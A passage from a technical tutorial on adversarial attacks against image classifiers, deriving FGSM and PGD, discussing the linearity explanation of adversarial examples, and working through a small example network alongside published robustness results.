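When an ℓ1 budget is larger than one pixel's range, the attacker uses the rest on the pixel with the next-largest derivative. This is why ℓ1 attacks change a few pixels strongly.

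Lyu and colleagues applied the ℓ2 step to handwritten digits. At an ℓ2 size of 1, the altered digits looked identical to the originals. With the perturbation magnified ten times, a 2 lost its bottom right corner and looked like a 7, a 3 looked more like an 8, and a 6 turned into a 5. They attribute these changes to the output error signal, which is the probabilities minus the label. When a network splits its probability between two digits, the signal has a large negative entry for the right digit and a large positive entry for the wrong one, so the step erases strokes of the right digit and draws strokes of the wrong one.

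### The targeted version

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label $t$, which reverses the sign of the step:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

In the backward pass, only the starting error signal changes, from $p - e_y$ to $p - e_t$. With more than two classes, the attacker has to choose a target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), uses either a random class or the one with the lowest predicted probability. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) explains that the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so the resulting mistake is more interesting.

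### When the step is exact

Since the gradient is exact at $x$, the only approximation in FGSM is to assume that the same slopes hold throughout the ℓ∞ ball.

For logistic regression, this approximation does no harm. Logistic regression is a classifier with one linear score, $z = w^{\top}x + b$, and the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-yz})$. Its input gradient is $-yw/(1 + e^{yz})$, so the FGSM step is $-\epsilon y \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. This lowers $yz$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, and since the score really is linear, no other perturbation in the ball can lower it further. The loss always rises as $yz$ falls, so FGSM finds the true worst input, and the loss there is

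$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - yz}\big).$$

The predicted label flips when $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ exceeds $yz$. The linear estimate of the new loss is too low because the logistic loss curves upwards, but this does not change which input is worst.

FGSM loses this guarantee with three or more classes, even in a linear model. Softmax regression has a separate weight vector for each class, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a single perturbation usually cannot align with all of them. For a ReLU network with one output score, the guarantee holds only if the budget is too small for any unit to switch on or off within the ball. For larger budgets, the attack's effectiveness depends on how well the linearisation approximates the loss.

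### FGSM on the example network

The example network with a single score classifies the input $(1, 1)$ correctly as $+1$, with a score of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. Its input gradient there is $(-0.182, -0.091)$. Both entries are negative, so with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.4$ FGSM lowers both inputs by 0.4:

$$x' = (1, 1) + 0.4 \times (-1, -1) = (0.6, 0.6).$$

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 0.274, so the predicted gain is $0.4 \times 0.274 = 0.109$ and the predicted loss is 0.31. A forward pass gives hidden pre-activations of $0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9$ and $-1.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3$, so the actual score is $0.9 - 2(0.3) = 0.3$ and the actual loss is 0.55. The loss rose about three times as much as the linear estimate predicted, but the score is still positive, so the predicted label does not change.

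Most of the difference comes from the second hidden unit switching on, which the gradient at $(1, 1)$ could not reflect. If that unit had stayed off, the score would have been 0.9 and the loss 0.34, so the upward curve of the logistic loss accounts for little of the difference.

The second unit also makes one of the two signs wrong. Once it is on, the score is $5x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 1.8$, so lowering the second input raises the score and works against the attack. Raising it to 1.4 instead gives the input $(0.6, 1.4)$, which is within the same budget and scores −0.9. In this network, FGSM finds the true worst input for budgets up to 0.04 but not for larger ones. A budget of about 0.26 is enough to change the label, but FGSM needs about 0.49. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the attack "was designed to be fast, rather than optimal".

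The ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps of size 0.4 show how misleading the linear estimate can be:

| Step | New input | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (FGSM) | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| ℓ2 | (0.64, 0.82) | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| ℓ1 | (0.60, 1.00) | 0.27 | 0.85 | −0.30 |

All three perturbed inputs lie within the ℓ∞ budget. FGSM has the largest predicted loss, as the derivation implies, but the smallest actual loss. The ℓ1 step has the smallest predicted loss and is the only one that changes the label, because it leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

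### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM partly to test their idea that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might be improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies close to almost every image. They suspected that the networks' strong non-linearity made this possible.

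Their argument starts from one linear unit, which computes $w^{\top}x$. A perturbation changes its activation by $w^{\top}\eta$, and the best choice under an ℓ∞ budget is $\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the unit has $n$ inputs and the mean absolute weight is $m$, the change is

$$w^{\top}\eta = \epsilon \|w\|_1 = \epsilon m n.$$

The size of each pixel's change does not depend on $n$, but the total effect on the activation grows with $n$. For a unit with 150,528 inputs (a 224 by 224 colour image), weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.007, the adversarial change in activation is about 10.5. If the signs of the pixel changes were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical total would be about 0.03. This explains how a network can be barely affected by random noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

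Goodfellow and colleagues note that people design deep networks, though nonlinear, to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. ReLUs are linear on either side of zero, and people tune sigmoid networks so that their units mostly avoid the large inputs where they flatten out. If this near-linearity causes the vulnerability, a perturbation that is quick to compute and optimal for a linear model should also fool deep networks.

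### The 2014 results

The attack worked on every type of model the team tried. The tests used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
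| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered digits. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so a maxout network is piecewise linear like a ReLU network. A perturbation with a budget of only 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

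The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 of 255 grey levels, eight times the 8/255 that later became common. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to the usual scale from 0 to 1. None of these models had any defence, and the figures are best read as evidence about what causes adversarial examples.

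Three more tests bear more directly on that cause. Averaging the predictions of twelve maxout networks hardly helped, and the error rate was still 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging should have removed many of them.

The team also varied $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4 and plotted the ten logits against $\epsilon$. The plots were nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This is much more consistent with adversarial examples filling broad regions than with them lying in small, scattered pockets.

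For contrast, the team also attacked a radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored point and are therefore far from linear. FGSM gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its mean confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images.

### Objections and replies

By 2016 the linear explanation was widely accepted, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that it appeared to be true. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the role of the number of inputs $n$. The change $w^{\top}\eta$ grows with $n$, but so does the activation $w^{\top}x$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so their ratio stays constant.

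To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s on 28-by-28 images and on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have over 50 times as many pixels.

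The ratio does not stay constant in the deep networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analyse. Standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as $n$ grows, which keeps the activations the same size, but the adversarial change still grows as $\sqrt{n}$, rather than as $n$ in the original argument.

Mathematicians have since proved that linear behaviour is enough to make many untrained networks vulnerable. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed this for two-layer networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the result to random convolutional networks of fixed depth. In that setting, one plain gradient step changes the label with at least 95% probability. For typical inputs, the step's ℓ2 length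 is roughly the length of the input divided by the square root of its dimension, which is close to the smallest that could work.

Their proof turns "linear enough" into a precise condition. With high probability, the score is at most some constant $a$ in size, the gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$ of the input. The slope along the gradient path therefore stays at or above $2C/3$. Following the path for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the score by at least

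$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. A longer argument shows that a single straight step also works. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and it applies to random weights, so it leaves open what training does.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier without adversarial examples. Their images had 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half more than halfway to white, and a person would then change their answer too. The classifier is perfectly linear and its input has 10,000 dimensions, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples, and the weights must also respond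 to something that people do not.

Tanay and Griffin offer one of several explanations for why weights end up like this. They argue that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data. If the images hardly vary in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction barely affects accuracy but lets small perturbations push images across it. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (little penalty on large weights) allowed much more tilting.

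Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point to compression as a source of adversarial vulnerability. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, so changing one feature also disturbs others. They trained small linear networks with a bottleneck and compared the perturbations that PGD found with the best ℓ2 step, which follows the gradient of the difference between two logits. The two had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. They describe the overlap between features as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Both accounts are compatible with Goodfellow's because they explain where the harmful weights come from without changing the linear attack.

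Measurements of trained networks support one part of the linear view and count against another. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance from CIFAR-10 images to the nearest decision boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so adversarial examples fill broad regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues had said. But networks trained on adversarial examples, which are harder to fool, had flatter boundaries than ordinary ones. If excess linearity alone made networks vulnerable, flatter boundaries should have made them easier to fool. The likely explanation is that linearity makes an attack easy to find, while the steepness of the loss determines how large it has to be, so small perturbations rarely fool a nearly linear function with gentle slopes.

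Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that researchers still do not agree on the cause of adversarial examples. Their own explanation is that the images a network assigns to each class fill so much of the space that every image is close to every class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set of images confidently assigned to one class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. They also object that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks with many steps do so much better than FGSM. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, one step would already be optimal.

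How serious this objection is depends on the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and attacked them with PGD, using a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 of 255 grey levels. The average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whatever the training method, and they conclude that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. Kurakin and colleagues tested larger budgets on an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training. The table gives its accuracy when the attacker aims for the least likely class, either in one step or in many small ones:

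| Budget (grey levels of 255) | One step | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

With a budget of 2 levels, a single step does nearly as much damage as many steps. Beyond 4 levels the single step gains nothing, and at 16 it does slightly less damage than at 8. A true worst-case attack could never get weaker as its budget grew, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. By 16 levels, the original gradient no longer describes the loss where the step lands, so an attacker does more damage by recomputing the gradient along the way.

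## PGD as repeated steps with projection

PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because the gradient at the original image can be inaccurate farther away, where the loss has curved or ReLU units have switched on or off.

### Why one long step misses

The error from curvature has a simple bound. Suppose that the gradient $g$ changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved. Then for any step $s$,

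$$\big| L(\theta, x+s, y) - L(\theta, x, y) - g^{\top}s \big| \le \frac{M}{2}\|s\|_2^2.$$

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the upper half of this inequality to bound the gain from one PGD step of ℓ2 length $\alpha$ by $\alpha\|g\|_2 + M\alpha^2/2$. The second term comes from curvature.

Because that term is quadratic, short steps are much more predictable than long ones. The linear estimate for a single step of length $\epsilon$ can be wrong by $M\epsilon^2/2$. If the attacker divides the same distance into $T$ steps and recomputes the gradient at each, the errors add up to at most

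$$T \times \frac{M}{2}\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{T}\Big)^2 = \frac{M\epsilon^2}{2T},$$

so twenty short steps reduce the bound to a twentieth.

A ReLU network has no such constant $M$ because its slope can jump at a single point. In the example network with one score, FGSM lowered both inputs from 1 to 0.6, but the second hidden unit switches on when they reach 0.9. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ describes only the first quarter of this path, where the score falls by 1.5 per unit of change in the inputs. Over the rest, it falls by 3.5 per unit.

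### The algorithm

Biggio's group combined gradient steps with a return to the allowed region in 2013. Three years later, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced a version with signed steps, the basic iterative method. It applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step size and clips the image after every step. Each step moved a pixel by one grey level out of 255, and the number of steps was the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. A budget of 16 levels therefore took 20 steps, four more than the minimum for moving a pixel to the edge of the ℓ∞ ball.

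Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, and this accounts for the word "descent" in the name. The team started from a random point in the ball instead of the original image, and used the attack both to test networks and to train more robust ones. The update is

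$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big) \Big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed input. In full, the attack under an ℓ∞ budget is:

```
u = x + random vector with every entry between -eps and eps
u = clip(u, 0, 1)
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of L(theta, u, y) with respect to u
    u = u + alpha * sign(g)
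    for each pixel i:
        u[i] = clip(u[i], max(0, x[i] - eps), min(1, x[i] + eps))
return u
```

The gradient line backpropagates the error signal to the input at the current point $u$. Each repetition also needs its own forward pass, because $u$ has changed and different hidden units may be on.

*Prior Convictions* (2018) notes that the direction of each step depends on the norm, as it does for a single step. Under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, the step has a fixed size however steep the loss is. Mądry and colleagues say they used signs because this makes the step size easier to choose. In the example network, a step of 0.2 times the raw gradient would move the first input by 0.036 at the start, but by more than 0.5 two steps later.

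### Deriving the projections

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection of a point $u$ is the point $v$ that solves

$$\min_{v} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - u_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i - \epsilon \le v_i \le x_i + \epsilon.$$

Each term involves one pixel and each constraint limits one pixel, so the attacker can solve for every $v_i$ separately. If $u_i$ is already in its interval, it stays where it is. If not, the nearest allowed value is the end of the interval that it passed:

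$$v_i = \min\big(x_i + \epsilon, \; \max(x_i - \epsilon, \; u_i)\big).$$

Each pixel must also lie between 0 and 1, which gives it a second interval. The overlap of two intervals is another interval, so a single clip enforces both limits exactly, as in the last line of the loop above.

For an ℓ2 budget, the allowed set is a round ball. A point $u$ outside it lies at a distance $\|u - x\|_2 > \epsilon$ from the centre, and by the triangle inequality every $v$ in the ball satisfies

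$$\|u - v\|_2 \ge \|u - x\|_2 - \|v - x\|_2 \ge \|u - x\|_2 - \epsilon.$$

The point on the sphere directly between $x$ and $u$ achieves this lower bound, so it is the projection:

$$v = x + \epsilon \, \frac{u - x}{\|u - x\|_2}.$$

This shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor and keeps its direction. Clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 keeps it in the ball, because the original pixels are already in that range and clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value. The clipped point satisfies both constraints, but it may not be the nearest such point to $u$.

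Projection onto either set also never increases the distance between two points. Each step starts in the set, so projecting its endpoint cannot make the step longer.

### PGD on the example network

The example skips the random start and begins at $x = (1, 1)$ so that the numbers are easy to check. The budget of $\epsilon = 0.4$ lets each input range from 0.6 to 1.4, and the step size is $\alpha = 0.2$. These inputs are not pixels, so they have no other limit.

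| Step | Current input | Score | Loss | Input gradient | After the signed step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.201 | (−0.18, −0.09) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.313 | (−1.34, 0.40) | (0.6, 1.0) | (0.6, 1.0) |
| 3 | (0.6, 1.0) | −0.3 | 0.854 | (−2.87, 0.86) | (0.4, 1.2) | (0.6, 1.2) |
| 4 | (0.6, 1.2) | −0.6 | 1.037 | (−3.23, 0.97) | (0.4, 1.4) | (0.6, 1.4) |
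| End | (0.6, 1.4) | −0.9 | 1.241 | | | |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM. At $(0.8, 0.8)$ the second hidden unit has a pre-activation of 0.1, so it is now on and the backward pass goes through it. The output error signal is −0.269, and the hidden error signals are $1 \times (-0.269) = -0.269$ and $-2 \times (-0.269) = 0.538$. The derivative for the second input is then $0.5(-0.269) + 1(0.538) = 0.403$. It was negative one step earlier, so the next PGD step raises this input instead of lowering it.

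After the second step the score is negative and the label is wrong. The third step would lower the first input to 0.4, which is outside the box, so the projection returns it to 0.6 while the second input keeps its full step. After the fourth step the point is in a corner of the box, and further steps would leave it there.

The final score of −0.9 is the lowest anywhere in the box, while FGSM only lowered the score to 0.3. The first hidden unit is on throughout the box, so there are two cases to check. With the second unit off, the score is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and its minimum is 1.05, at $(0.75, 0.6)$. With the second unit on, the score is $5x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 1.8$, and its minimum is −0.9, at $(0.6, 1.4)$.

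The gradient at $(1, 1)$ does not show that this corner is the best one. The linear estimate of the loss increase from moving there is 0.036, a third of the estimate for the FGSM step, but the actual increase is 1.04.

### Steps and restarts

The basic cost is one forward and one backward pass per step, or $T$ of each, plus a final forward pass if the attacker wants to check the last label. With $R$ random starts, the attacker runs the whole procedure $R$ times and keeps the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues report how accuracy falls as the attack gets more expensive, on an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD, with $\epsilon = 0.3$:

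| Attack | Forward–backward pairs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On their CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 grey levels, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

On a robust network, most of this effort goes into images on which the attack never succeeds, while the others usually need only a few steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255 and found that the median image needed only three steps. On adversarially robust networks, the median was two or three steps for the images on which PGD succeeded. Three widely used attack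 libraries still run every step because they do not check whether the predicted label has already changed.

The step size $\alpha$ must be large enough for the point to cross the box in $T$ steps. A pixel that starts at the centre can reach the edge only if $\alpha T \ge \epsilon$, and one that starts at a random position on the wrong side may need $\alpha T$ to be almost $2\epsilon$. $\alpha T$ should be larger still to allow for steps in the wrong direction. If the attack on the example network had stopped after two steps, the minimum needed to reach the edge with $\alpha = 0.2$, it would have ended at $(0.6, 1.0)$ with a score of −0.3, because the first step lowered the second input.

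A large fixed step can make PGD oscillate around a maximum of the loss without reaching it. Suppose the loss, as a function of the perturbation to one pixel, peaks at 0.07, and $\alpha = 0.1$. PGD steps from 0 to 0.1, overshooting the peak, then steps back to 0 and repeats this indefinitely. Halving the step gets it closer, but it then alternates between 0.05 and 0.10.

The sign function causes this, because it takes a full step however flat the loss has become. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes signed PGD as ordinary projected gradient steps with an unusual step size. Dividing a derivative $g_i$ by its absolute value gives its sign, so pixel $i$ has an effective step size of $\alpha/|g_i|$, which grows as the gradient shrinks. This rule can prevent convergence even on convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. *The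 Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) proposes a version that never lets a pixel's effective step size grow, so the steps get smaller as the gradient does. Under the paper's assumptions, this version converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Doldo and colleagues used this cycling to stop PGD early. PGD with a fixed step is deterministic once its starting point is chosen, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it must repeat the same loop. They stored a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of each perturbation and stopped when one recurred. On one ImageNet network, this cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million and left the measured robust accuracy unchanged. The reduction ranged from over 95% on several CIFAR networks to under 2% on two others. All the cycles they found were on the boundary of the ball.

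### Momentum and Auto-PGD

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running sum of the past ones:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight old gradients keep, and setting $\mu = 0$ recovers the basic iterative method. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops a single steep one from dominating the sum. Momentum is meant to smooth out erratic changes of direction and carry the search past small local maxima.

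On the Inception v3 image classifier, FGSM had a success rate of 72.3%, and the iterative attack reached 100% with or without momentum. When Dong and colleagues tested the same perturbed images on a different network, Inception v4, the success rate was 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for the plain iterative attack and 48.8% for the iterative attack with momentum. They think plain iteration fits the perturbation too closely to the network used to compute it.

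Momentum can also slow an attack. On the example network with $\mu = 1$, the first gradient still outweighs the second when the second hidden unit switches on, so the second step goes to $(0.6, 0.6)$, the point where FGSM failed. The attack reverses direction one step late and takes six steps instead of four to reach the best corner.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) aimed to eliminate the need to choose a step size. They observed that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are tiny, and that tiny steps do not give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

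Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a very large step of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball. It moves three quarters of the way along the usual projected step, adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum, and projects again. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. With a budget of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack has time to explore before it concentrates on one area. It halves the step in either of two cases:

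- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not cut there.

After each cut, the search resumes from the best point it has found.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was modest. The most reliable fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00%.

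Doldo and colleagues dispute even this advantage. In their tests, plain PGD with a step of $\epsilon/4$ was the stronger attack on five of seven CIFAR networks. However, Auto-PGD seems too weak in their results. For one CIFAR-10 network that both teams tested at 8/255, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD with five restarts, but Croce and Hein got 61.74% from a single run of 100 iterations. Plain PGD reduced accuracy to 62.01% on that network, so the two attacks were probably about equally strong there.

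### The landscape experiment

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima in the ball, and a gradient attack might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from $10^5$ random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off.

The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Some perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM perturbations never do. Yet for any one image the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

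From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is in effect the strongest first-order attack, meaning an attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They accepted that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system is considered secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. If the conjecture is true, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack.

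Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*. Their attack first computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a whole region around the current point, and uses the slope of those bounds as a direction. For example, if the output lies between $2x$ and $2x + 3$ throughout the region, the slope is 2, regardless of how the output varies locally. After several such steps, the attack switches to ordinary PGD. On two MNIST images, PGD alone failed from all $10^5$ random starts, but it succeeded more than 50,000 times when the bound-based steps had first moved those starts to a better area.

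Wang and colleagues chose the two images because PGD failed on them, so their overall success rates on three adversarially trained networks are more informative:

| MNIST network | PGD | With interval-guided starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 39.2% | 56.2% |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional, released by Mądry's group | 7.2% | 11.6% |

On the two fully connected networks, PGD had as much computing time as the interval attack. PGD could have reached the better maxima, but uniform random starts did not find them. This counts against the conjecture even if the interval attack is not strictly first-order because it uses bounds over a region rather than gradients of the loss at a point. With $2^{784}$ corners in the box and only about $2^{17}$ starts, the narrow spread of final losses was weak evidence about the rest of the box.

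Exact methods also show that PGD misses adversarial examples. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) assigned a variable equal to 0 or 1 to each ReLU that could be on or off within the ball. Fixing the values of these variables leaves a linear problem. The two-case check of the example network uses the same idea. Given enough time, their program either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. For one robustly trained MNIST network with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved all the others safe. It found more adversarial examples than PGD did on every kind of network they tested.

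Croce and Hein's results suggest how large the error is in practice. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the published robust accuracy was 47.04%, and AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, lowered it to 44.04%. On the group's MNIST network, robust accuracy was 90.57% under Auto-PGD and 88.56% under a random search that uses no gradients. PGD therefore approximates the worst case to within a few percentage points on these networks, but the 17-point gap on one of Wang's networks shows that this does not hold in general. When PGD finds an adversarial example, it proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but the network may still be vulnerable there if PGD fails to find one.

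### What theory guarantees

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that PGD reaches a local maximum in one simplified setting. The proof covers a two-layer network with random weights and a smooth activation function, a squared-error loss, and a budget measured in the ℓ2 norm. Each step follows the gradient rather than its sign.

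The proof has two stages. Inside the ball the gradient does not vanish, so each step raises the loss by at least an amount proportional to the step size $\eta$, and the point soon reaches the boundary. The boundary has no saddle points where it could stall. With high probability, PGD comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of a local maximum in at most about $1/\eta^2$ steps, and it converges fully if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. This agrees with the observation that most PGD runs end on the boundary.

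The theorem's conditions are far from those met in practice. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as $d^{5/2}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, that is about 17 million units for a 28-by-28 image. The perturbation budget must also be small, and the weights must be random, as they are only before training. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a local maximum and gives no bound on how far it is below the global maximum.

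### Following PGD step by step

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the whole path of the attack instead of just the end point. The study used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, and one small convolutional network trained in three ways: normally, against PGD with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and against PGD with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The attack took 20 steps of $\epsilon/4$ from a random start, on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

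| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Against $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Against $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The normally trained network mostly failed at the first step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, since these networks' accuracies differ by 60 percentage points at $\epsilon = 0.2$. But the curves come from attacks with $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the accuracies are 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar curves.

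At the first step, the mean cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained against $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.20 for the one trained against $\epsilon = 0.2$, although the two were about equally robust to this attack. On the second network, the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the gradient one step later, so an attacker gains more from recomputing it. The experiment used only one dataset and one small architecture, so it is unclear whether larger networks behave the same way.

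## Which networks have large input gradients

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and on how quickly a change to the input can close that gap. Backpropagation can be used to compute this rate. Dividing the gap by the rate gives a rough estimate of the perturbation size needed, and a smaller value means the network is more vulnerable at that input.

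### The margin divided by the gradient

The margin over a wrong class $j$ is the difference between two logits, $m_j(x) = s_y(x) - s_j(x)$. The label becomes wrong when any margin falls below zero. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation of a linear function lowers $m_j$ by $\epsilon$ times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, the dual norm. Setting this equal to the margin gives the first-order distance to an error:

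$$\epsilon \approx \min_{j \ne y} \frac{m_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x m_j(x)\|_1}.$$

For a network with a single score $z$, the distance is $|z| / \|\nabla_x z\|_1$.

For the two-pixel network with classes A and B, the margin is 0.4 and its gradient is $(4, 2)$, so the estimate is $0.4/6 \approx 0.067$. This is close to 0.071, the size at which an error first becomes possible, found by checking each linear piece of the network.

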